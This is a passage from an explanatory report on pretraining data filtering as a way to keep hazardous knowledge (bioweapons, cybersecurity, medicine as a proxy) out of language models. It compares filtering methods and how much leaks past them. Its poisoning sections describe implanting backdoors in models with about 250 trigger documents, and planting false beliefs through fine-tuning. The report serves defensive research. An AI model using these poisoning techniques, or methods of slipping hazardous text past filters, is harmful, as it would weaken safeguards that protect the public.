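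Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocation. Training reduces the average prediction error, or loss, and a model with limited capacity does best to spend each bit where it reduces the loss most. A bit spent on a fact is worth more if the fact comes up more often. A bit spent on web text helps with grammar, common phrases and everything else on the web, but its value falls as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as C + A × M^(−α), where A, C and α are constants, one more unit of capacity reduces it by α × A × M^(−α−1). When facts make up a small part of the mixture, a fact becomes worth storing once its frequency f in the training data satisfies approximately

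f > α × A / M^(α+1)

All the biographies in the table were equally frequent, so they became worth storing at about the same point. Below that point, more training does not help, because storing the web text is still a better use of capacity. This would also explain why biographies of random strangers did less lasting damage in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. A model can't reduce its loss much by storing details about people who will probably never appear again, so those details competed little with the useful facts once the useful facts had appeared often enough in training.

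The theory assumes that training finds the best possible allocation, which real training only approximates, but its main prediction held up fairly well. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving groups of biographies very different frequencies and finding the frequency at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, based on how the loss on web text changed with model size.

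### Why developers can't rely on this effect

With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer. The 70-million-parameter models began to learn the biographies at a share of around 30%. If the relationship held all the way to 70 billion parameters, the critical share would be about 0.01%. That is a very long extrapolation, but larger models can clearly learn rarer facts, so the next model may learn facts that were too rare for last year's.

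The number of facts matters because the threshold applies to each fact rather than to the topic as a whole. If 1,000 facts fill 0.01% of the training data, each appears, on average, a hundred times as often as it would if 100,000 facts shared the same space. Gu and colleagues used this to improve learning in a 410-million-parameter model, which had learned practically nothing from 1.28 million biographies at a 20% share of the data. When they discarded three quarters of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, accuracy on the original set rose to 23.5%, close to the maximum of about 25% possible with the biographies that remained. Short statements help for the same reason. Adding condensed versions of real Wikipedia biographies, equal to 30% of the original text, increased the number of facts learned twentyfold without changing the overall share. A small set of hazardous facts, restated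 briefly in many places, could therefore exceed the threshold even if the topic is a tiny part of the data.

Released models follow the same broad trend. Gu and colleagues used visits to a Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how often its facts appear online, and found that larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families could answer questions about less popular subjects. The slope of this relationship differed between families, and the relationship is too loose for precise predictions. When the researchers used it to infer GPT-4's size from its answers, their 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. A developer would have similar trouble predicting which hazardous facts are too rare for a model to learn.

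Testing a small model first could even mislead developers. They often try out a data mixture on a small model before training a large one, and the small model may know nothing about a hazardous method simply because its limited capacity was better used for web text. Gu and colleagues warn that developers can infer little from such a result about a larger model trained on the same data. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds that the capacity a model gives to knowledge and to mathematics does not grow in proportion to model size, so developers can't simply scale up the small model's result.

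Large models may store rare facts even when they fail to produce them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of a sample of Wikipedia pages and found that models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had stored the obscure facts almost as often as the popular ones but had more trouble recalling them. This doesn't show that models store every fact that appears once or twice in their training data, because a page with few visitors is not necessarily rare in that data, and developers take care to include Wikipedia. But a wrong answer to a direct question is weak evidence that a large model had no room for the fact.

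## How well does filtering the training data keep knowledge out?

Developers can't count on a hazardous fact being too rare for a model to learn, so they may try to filter out the text it could be learned from. Even a mid-sized research model trains on hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter has to use little compute as well as be accurate. Developers also add other text to replace what the filter removes.

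In published experiments, filtering greatly reduced what small models knew about the target subject and did little damage elsewhere. There is much less evidence for frontier models, partly because their developers publish little about what they filter.

### A keyword search followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues scanned about 410 million documents for text on biological threats, using a keyword search for most of the sorting to save computation. They built the keyword list by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the hazard-related papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. Llama then judged whether each term by itself pointed to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if the hazard-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

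Nearly 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest included a lot of harmless text. In a test that mixed labelled papers with web pages, only 44% of the documents the search flagged contained target knowledge.

A second stage can still keep the other documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to recognise target knowledge. Experts had labelled only scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear online as a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a model rewrite papers in those forms and added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier scored long documents in pieces and rejected the whole document if any piece's score exceeded the threshold.

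Building this pipeline and running it on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. The share should be smaller for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it.

### What the filtered models had learned

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens formed a finishing phase with more scientific text and exam-style questions. The table compares an unfiltered model with three filtered ones on general tests and on the two stricter sets of WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores about 25%. In the "Separate scoring" column, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

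| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the finishing phase | Multiple choice | Separate scoring | General knowledge exam | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

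When answers were scored separately, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of this may be test-taking skill. The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents to lower scores further, but the scores often rose. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the questions.

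Filtering did little harm to general abilities. The keyword filter alone lowered the score on the general knowledge exam by 1.7 points, and using the classifier in the finishing phase reduced the drop to 0.1. Almost all of the rise in the four-test average in that row comes from a single test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, so the rise doesn't show that filtering made the model better.

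O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, an unlearning method, to the unfiltered model. It did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse with separate scoring. These tests alone give little reason to prefer filtering. The main advantage of filtering is that it is harder to undo by retraining.

### Anthropic's more cautious filter

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they made some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful examples, and the standard version answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless ones. The researchers used these examples to compare several classifiers, including a simple word-based classifier and Sonnet itself with written instructions on what to flag. They measured accuracy with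 the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the entire training dataset would have cost too much, so the researchers used the smaller model.

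Chen and colleagues also combined the two classifiers in a two-step filter. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They think this may be because real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones Sonnet wrote. A filter that scores well on synthetic examples may therefore still fail, and the only sure test is to train a model on the filtered data.

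With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure it against the 25% that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

At the same threshold, the filter caused no significant drop on any test of useful abilities, including prose, code and ordinary chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. This makes it hard to predict the filter's effect on a stronger model.

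The reduction is smaller than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because Chen and colleagues picked a threshold that did no measurable harm to useful abilities, whereas O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The models and questions also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the filters.

### Removing words instead of documents

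Rathi and Radford measured how coarse document filtering is. Only about 23% of the documents in a collection of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine.

To filter single tokens, Rathi and Radford needed examples with a label on every token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They had Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, and kept about 600. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They also extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any activity on a medical feature, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. This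 method took too much computation to run on the full dataset, so they used it to train a smaller classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

They tried two ways of filtering the tokens that this classifier flagged. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical token and can use it to predict the words that follow, but the training program ignores how well the model predicted the token itself. No update therefore directly teaches the model to produce that token. With removal, the program also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This prevents the model from learning about medical words from their context, which masking may allow, but it leaves gaps in the sentences.

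Rathi and Radford tested the trade-off in models with 521 million parameters, setting the classifiers to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering did.

Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions after token filtering. Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in other subjects did not change. The effect was also clear in free-form answers to health questions. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model attributed it to food but listed the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

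### How to calculate a compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford's smaller models did poorly on medical exams even without filtering, so exam scores can't show how the effect of filtering changes with model size. The researchers instead compared the models' loss on medical articles and converted the difference into a compute slowdown.

They first trained unfiltered models of several sizes and recorded how the loss L on medical text fell as training compute C grew. The relationship roughly follows

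L = k × C^(−α)

where k and α are constants. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C_f reaches a certain loss. The curve gives the smaller amount of compute, C_b, with which an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss. Then

compute slowdown = C_f / C_b

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and over 7,000 times with token removal. An unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model.

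Such large numbers can come from moderate differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If α were 0.05, for example, filtering that raises the loss by 10% would produce a slowdown of 1.1^20, or about 7. Filtering that raises it by 56% would produce a slowdown of about 7,000.

The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than the figure of 30. Rathi and Radford's models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, so a seven-thousandth of the largest budget is well below the smallest model's budget, and the calculation must extend the unfiltered curve beyond the models they trained. Measuring by loss also favours token filtering, because a filtered model is never trained to predict medical words. The exam results are therefore important, because they show that the model had also lost the ability to answer questions.

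### Why the slowdown grew with model size

Both kinds of filtering produced larger slowdowns in larger models. Filtered models did improve on medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. If their loss follows m × C^(−β), with β smaller than α, then setting the two losses equal gives

compute slowdown = (m / k)^(1/α) × C_f^(1 − β/α)

The exponent of C_f is positive, so the slowdown grows with compute. If β were half of α, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

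In the same example, the larger filtered model still knows more about medicine than the smaller one, since an unfiltered model would need ten times as much compute to match it. The slowdown measures how far filtering holds a model back, but a developer also needs to know whether the model has learned enough to help an attacker, and can't tell that from a large slowdown.

The trend may not continue, either. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses, and filtering would then start to become less effective with scale. They call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters.

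Filtering also works much better if it starts early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, training on unfiltered data for the first 40% of the run made filtering about ten times less effective by the same measure. Developers who clean only the last part of the data therefore lose much of the benefit.

### What filtering costs

The loss of useful knowledge is a much bigger drawback of filtering than the computation it requires. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter discarded documents that contained two or more terms from a list that includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "vertebrate cells". This loss barely affects scores on the general tests because few of their questions require specialised biology. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target.

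A better classifier would make fewer of these mistakes, but even a perfect one would remove dual-use text, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, for every future user.

Developers could address this by offering two models, as Li and colleagues propose for unlearning. Rathi and Radford suggest training a copy of the filtered model on the missing text for approved users, which they expect to cost much less than training a second model from scratch. The switchable modules mentioned earlier could make the copy unnecessary. AE Studio (2026), which developed them with Anthropic, reports that one modular model matched several models each trained from scratch, at every size tested. The claim comes from a company press release, so it deserves some caution.

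Mistakes in a filter are also expensive to correct. A company can update a classifier that screens users' questions without retraining the model, but if it removes the wrong text before pretraining, it may have to train the model again. O'Brien and colleagues could afford to compare several filters because their models were small, and all their pretraining runs fitted within a computing contract of $476,000. Frontier developers would have to choose a filter based largely on tests with smaller models.

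Those developers may also struggle to find a model good enough to label their data. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use.

Filtering may be better suited to controlling what a model knows than how it behaves. Earlier researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise information to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, whereas technical facts come from a small set of documents.

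### What developers say they filter

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer filtered, what method it used, how much it removed or how it measured success.

OpenAI's model card for the open-weight model it released that year is typical. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that AI companies reveal little about pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright.

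The Chinese company Moonshot AI has been more forthcoming. In October 2026, it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion parameters, and it plans to publish the model's weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

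The comparison is useful because Moonshot trained both versions, but it shows a limited effect. The filtered model failed twice as often, yet it still succeeded in about four of five cases and did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the result, and the comparison can't separate the effects of filtering text and removing practice tasks.

Hacking may also be harder to filter than biology because it relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Timing could be another reason for the modest effect. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material from mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, and from reinforcement learning. If Moonshot did not filter the earlier data, Rathi and Radford's results suggest that it missed much of the possible benefit.

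### Can a capable model do without the missing text?

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team found it easy and cheap to remove the safeguards from highly capable open models. Removing a filtered model's refusals does not give it the knowledge it never learned.

Critics reply that the user can supply the missing text in the prompt or let the model search for it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down this danger, pointing out that anyone with a search engine could find the same text without a model. Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead authors, now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, 2026). He writes that he already knows how to program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments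 around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who can find the facts might still gain a great deal from a model that helps put them to use.

A capable model might also work out what it was never taught. One reader of O'Brien's original announcement argued that a model could design a bomb from ordinary physics and chemistry even if it had read nothing about bombs. Preventing this would require removing either the science or the ability to reason, which are what make the model useful.

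None of the three filtering experiments tests this objection. O'Brien and colleagues' models weren't trained as assistants and mostly answered single factual questions, so their failure to reconstruct a method is weak evidence that a frontier model would fail too. But some hazardous knowledge consists of experimental results, which even a very good reasoner can't always predict. The objection is probably strongest for methods that follow from textbook science and weakest for arbitrary details.

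Some evidence that models can reconstruct filtered knowledge comes from models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) concluded that filtering out hazardous data may not be particularly effective for these models, in part because simple classifiers could detect dual-use signals in their activations. Related organisms have similar sequences, so harmless sequences may reveal more about the missing data than harmless text would about missing text.

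O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time and wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about hazardous material in its prompt. Rathi and Radford think filtering would be useful even if models could work out the missing information. A model that has to work out a dangerous method would probably do much of that in its written reasoning, where a monitoring system is more likely to notice it. That benefit depends on someone monitoring the model, which open-weight developers can't ensure.

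## What happens when a filter misses some documents?

Every filter misses something, and the model trains on whatever gets through. We can't reliably predict from published experiments how many leaked documents would teach a model a hazardous fact. In one set of experiments, 250 documents were enough to implant a simple behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Measurements of forgetting suggest that ten would usually be too few for a seven-billion-parameter model to learn a fact. A filter that catches 99% of the relevant documents can easily miss between ten and 250 of them.

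### From filter recall to exposures

If 10,000 documents in the training data state a fact, a filter with 99% recall leaves 100 of them, and one with 99.9% recall leaves ten. Both recall figures may be optimistic. Shilov and colleagues cite 98% recall for the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues, and at that rate 200 documents would remain.

Chang and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of how much a model would retain from these documents. Assume that the gain from each exposure fades independently, according to their formula. If exposures come every Δ updates and a gain disappears after τ updates (the learnability threshold), then just before each new exposure the model still has

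remaining gain = a × [log(τ/Δ) + log(τ/2Δ) + log(τ/3Δ) + …]

The unit is the gain from one exposure, and the sum stops before the first negative term. The table uses OLMo-7B's values for reworded sentences, a = 0.23 and τ = 20,800, with the documents spread evenly over the model's 358,000 updates.

| Filter recall | Leaked documents | Updates between exposures | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
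| No filter | 10,000 | 36 | 58 |
| 98% | 200 | 1,790 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 3,580 | 0.4 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 35,800 | 0 |

The figure of 58 isn't realistic, because the model would be almost certain of the answer long before that. But the other rows suggest that even 98% recall makes a large difference. With 100 leaked documents, the model would always carry over less than half of the gain from one exposure.

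To push the average interval beyond the threshold, a filter needs

recall > 1 − T / (N × τ)

where T is the number of updates in the whole run and N is the number of documents that state the fact. For OLMo-7B, T/τ is about 17. A fact with 1,000 documents therefore requires 98.3% recall, one with 10,000 requires 99.83%, and one with 100,000 requires 99.98%. An obscure laboratory detail is easier to keep out than a well-known one, even if the filter is equally good at spotting both.

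Documents don't arrive at regular intervals, though. If ten leaked documents fall at random points in the run, about four of the nine gaps between them will be shorter than 20,800 updates. There is also roughly a one in ten chance that at least one falls in the last 1% of training, when the model has little time left to forget it. Saving scientific text for the end, as O'Brien and colleagues did, makes such a late leak more likely. Larger models probably have longer thresholds, so the table may understate the risk for frontier models.

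Recall is also an average over a whole subject. If 100 hazardous facts have 10,000 documents each, a filter that catches every document about 99 of them and none about the last has 99% recall, yet the model trains on all 10,000 documents about the last fact. This could happen if that fact has its own jargon, or if people mostly discuss it in a language the classifier handles badly.

### Random labelling errors

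Rathi and Radford measured the cost of mistakes by making their own filter worse. They took the labels from their best token classifier, flipped them at random with a chosen probability, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If each label flips with probability r, the error rate becomes

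error = 0.89 × r + 0.11 × (1 − r)

so flipping one label in ten raises it from 11% to about 19%.

The compute slowdown on medical text fell as a power of the error rate, so each doubling of the error rate, whether from 11% to 22% or from 22% to 44%, divided the slowdown by the same factor. Additional errors therefore reduce the slowdown most when the filter is accurate, and only a little when it is already poor.

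These flips only roughly imitate leaked documents. They work in both directions, so the model loses ordinary words as well as gaining medical ones. They also affect single tokens, so if one label in ten flips, about a tenth of the flagged tokens get through in every medical document, whereas a real filter may catch one document completely and miss the next.

Rathi and Radford compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removes anything that might be medical. This raises recall but also discards a lot of harmless text. They argue that a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from the text that remains, because an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the target text but not quite all of the rest. In their tests, more aggressive filtering moved models towards the desired combination of poor medical and good general performance as they grew, but it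 also made them worse on everything at a given size.

This argument relies on large models learning well from small amounts of text, but that ability is also why Rathi and Radford worry about the few documents a filter misses. Experiments on models with at most 521 million parameters can't determine which effect would be stronger.

Better labels would reduce the need for such a low threshold. When good labels are hard to get, token classifiers seem to work better than document classifiers. Rathi and Radford used a small classifier, built on a 13-million-parameter model, to label text for training a much larger one. The larger classifier outperformed the small one when both classified tokens, but did worse when both classified documents.

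### Leaking a fixed share of the examples

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) derived a formula for the effect of a partial leak. The main experiments trained models to predict moves in chess games. The models read every game in full, but the training program ignored most of their predictions of how a player responds to check. Marosi and Antal varied the share f of these responses that still counted towards training.

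They then measured the odds that a model would choose a legal escape over a move that leaves the king in danger. Among models that were equally good at predicting the rest of the game, the odds followed

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where odds(1) belong to a model trained on all the responses and odds(0) to a model trained on none.

Early in training, a model trained on none of the responses had about 13% of the full odds because of what it had learned from other moves. A 1% leak would raise this only slightly, to 14%. Late in training, the model had only 1.4% of the full odds, because the model trained on all the responses had improved more. A 1% leak would then raise the figure to 2.4%, and a 0.1% leak would raise it to 1.5%. Leaks therefore make more difference as models improve, but even a 1% leak leaves the model far behind an unfiltered one.

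The formula's predictions matched the results for chess models with 64 million parameters, even when only 1% leaked through. The formula also worked for knowledge of country capitals in seven-billion-parameter models that kept 30% of the relevant training signal. For other skills, the researchers had to adjust it to fit the results. Training on a tenth of the chess responses had the same effect as training on all of them at a tenth of the normal weight. This makes Rathi and Radford's scattered token errors seem a more reasonable substitute for leaked documents.

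But a king is in check on about 7% of the boards, so even a 1% leak contains many examples of the same rule. A model that has learned the rule from some of them can apply it to the others. If ten documents containing a fact leak, the model can't work out that fact from a general rule, and it may forget the fact between exposures.

### Is the number or the percentage more important?

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data, provides document counts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. The intended behaviour was producing gibberish.

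The researchers counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, which trained on the standard amount for its size, and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens. The percentage needed fell more than twentyfold while the number of documents needed stayed about the same, perhaps because larger models learn more from each document.

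If facts behave the same way, recall has to improve as training sets grow. Suppose a developer collects ten times as much text, and the number of documents about a hazardous method rises from 10,000 to 100,000. A filter with 99% recall would then miss 1,000 of them instead of 100, and the developer would need 99.9% recall to get back to 100. Shilov and colleagues also conclude from the poisoning results that larger models require more accurate classifiers.

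Other results from Souly and colleagues closely resemble Chang and colleagues' findings about facts. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on documents that taught it a backdoor: switching from English to German after a trigger. When they packed more of these documents into each update, the model needed more documents in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the number of separate updates matters, which would make exposures a better unit than documents. Copies of the model saved a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end learned the backdoor about equally fast. Once training returned to clean text, the backdoor faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates.

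This similarity makes it doubtful that the number stays constant no matter how much clean text a developer adds. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a poisoned document appeared about once every billion tokens. In OLMo-7B's 1.5 trillion tokens, 100 leaked documents would appear about once every 15 billion. Souly and colleagues didn't test intervals that long, which give a model more time to forget.

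### Why a trigger may be easier to implant than a fact

An attacker can choose a trigger that appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model has almost no chance to learn a different response to it from ordinary text. The name of a chemical or virus, however, appears in many documents unrelated to the hazardous method, and the model learns from these to expect other continuations.

Producing gibberish is also easy to learn. Any random string of tokens counts as success, so the model doesn't need to store anything specific. Each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, all teaching the same response, while a leaked paper might state the crucial temperature once. Switching languages is harder to learn, but a model that can already write German only has to learn when to use it.

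Souly and colleagues also used only the exact trigger from training in their tests, but for a fact to be useful, a model has to recall it in response to questions worded in many ways. Someone planning an attack would also need the model to combine it with other facts.

However, a real fact, unlike a trigger, fits with everything else the model has read, so related text may already have made the right answer fairly probable. The failure of 100 poisoned documents to implant a backdoor therefore doesn't show that 100 leaked documents are safe. Souly and colleagues also studied only a few kinds of backdoor and leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

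### Average performance won't reveal a leak

Another theory of poisoning is about percentages. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a share ε of its training data is corrupt. In their experiments, the relative increase Δ roughly followed

Δ = C × ε^a

where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training, and a isn't a whole number.

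This is surprising because simple theories predict a = 2. In these theories, a fully trained model's parameters minimize its error on clean text, and a small amount of poison moves them by a distance proportional to ε. The error is nearly flat around its minimum, so it rises only with the square of that distance, or as ε².

Halder and colleagues attribute the fractional exponent to the importance of rare examples. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples lets in less poison but loses useful information. The best compromise depends on ε, and this changes the exponent. In a simplified model, they derive exponents of q/(q + 2) or 2 − 2/q, depending on the ratio of data to parameters. A smaller q means extreme examples are more common. If q were 4, cutting the share of poison tenfold would reduce the damage about fivefold in the first case and about thirtyfold in the second, compared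 with a hundredfold with an exponent of 2.

All of these exponents imply that a fixed number of bad documents does less damage to average performance as the dataset grows. This is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, who measured whether a particular behaviour worked. A few hundred documents can teach a model one response without noticeably affecting its predictions of ordinary text. So a developer has to test for the hazardous knowledge itself, because normal average performance doesn't rule out a leak.

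### Document counts for individual facts

None of these filtering and poisoning experiments varies the number of leaked documents about a single hazardous or proxy fact. The closest experiment is in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026). The researchers took Qwen3-8B, an open model that had already completed pretraining, and trained it further on 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents about each of 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

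Most of the improvement came with the first 100 documents, which is roughly the number a filter with 99% recall would leave in the example above. But the model trained only on documents about the 40 facts, with no ordinary text in between to make it forget them, which should make the facts easier to learn than in pretraining. On the other hand, a false claim may conflict with what a model has already learned, which should make it harder to learn than a true one. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

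Filtering out the text that supports a set of facts can also have less effect than expected. In *Under the Influence* (2026), it lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3.7 percentage points in one training set and 3.2 in another, made up of Wikipedia articles. Documents that the filter missed could explain part of this, but so could clues in other text or a test that lets models guess from the options. The result therefore doesn't show how many documents a model needs to learn a fact.

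### Containing what the filter misses

Gradient routing can reduce the damage from missed documents by confining what a model learns from target text to a removable region of the network. It works even on unlabelled text, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

Training on labelled text first builds components in the reserved region that predict the target subject well. When the model then reads an unlabelled document on the same subject, these components reduce its prediction error, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. This works only if the reserved region is active while the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues saw no such benefit with an older method that sends each document to a separate sub-network, because the sub-network for target text never helped predict the unlabelled documents.

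In one experiment, they confined updates for the word "California" to a single number among the model's activations. That number also became associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and other related words, although the researchers had labelled none of them. In another, they tried to remove knowledge of stories about forests from a model with 28 million parameters. When they labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and routing more text did more damage.

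Selective Gradient Masking, Shilov and colleagues' refined technique, reduces this damage by changing where the masking happens. Cloud and colleagues block the error signal as it travels backwards through the network, which disturbs the updates to the remaining parameters and still allows some target text to change parts outside the reserved region. Shilov and colleagues instead compute the whole gradient as usual, then cancel the updates outside the region.

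They tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target knowledge. In each layer of their largest model for this test, with 64 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 units in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. They then left a growing share of the Spanish text unlabelled. To express how much the model still learned from that text after they had deleted the reserved region, they defined

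leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000. Dividing this second number, the equivalent tokens, by the first gives a leakage of about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

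Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Smaller models, down to eight million parameters, had higher leakage, which suggests the method might work better at larger scales. If a leakage of 2% also applied to facts, 100 leaked documents would teach a model about as much as two documents normally would. But a language is a very different target from a single fact. The model had plenty of labelled Spanish to learn from, and every unlabelled story used many of the same words.

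The second test was closer to real filtering. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's topic labels. Articles on other topics also contain some biology, so the labels missed part of it. The method removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did. It also removed more than a stricter filter that discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well, and it preserved more knowledge of those three subjects.

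The drawback is that the model learns everything else more slowly. To reach the same general performance as ordinary training, it needs 5% more computation according to one part of Shilov and colleagues' paper and 6% more according to another. In the bilingual test, with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final model predicted English about as well as a filtered model that was 80% of the way through training. O'Brien and colleagues' filter, by comparison, used less than 1% of the computation for one training run. For a frontier developer, even 5% would be a large expense, and nobody knows whether the figure would hold in a model thousands of times larger.

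*DETER* (2026) filters 20% of the text out of ordinary training. It uses the quarter of the removed text that is most likely to be medical to push the model away from medical knowledge during pretraining. The model still learns as usual from the documents that the filter misses, so the push has to weaken what it learns from them too. The experiments used medicine as the proxy and models with up to about one billion parameters.

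Both approaches depend on the missed documents resembling the ones the classifier caught. That is a fair assumption if the errors are random, but a much weaker one if the classifier misses every document about a method because they describe it in terms the classifier doesn't detect.

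## Can a model combine two facts it learned separately?

A filter can remove every document that states a hazardous fact and still leave two harmless facts that together imply it. Language models can sometimes combine two such facts without writing out their reasoning, but they mostly fail when each fact appeared only by itself in training. The best explanation so far is that a model can use a fact as the second step of a combination only if some training text has already used it as a second step. Such text is likely to exist for well-known facts but much less likely for obscure ones.

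### Two lookups in one pass

Answering the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires two facts: the inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. If a model first writes "Tesla died at 86", it can recall one fact at a time. If it has to answer immediately, it must recall both within the single computation that produces the first token of the answer. Combining facts without writing out the intermediate step is called latent two-hop reasoning, and the number 86, which links the two facts, is called the bridge entity.

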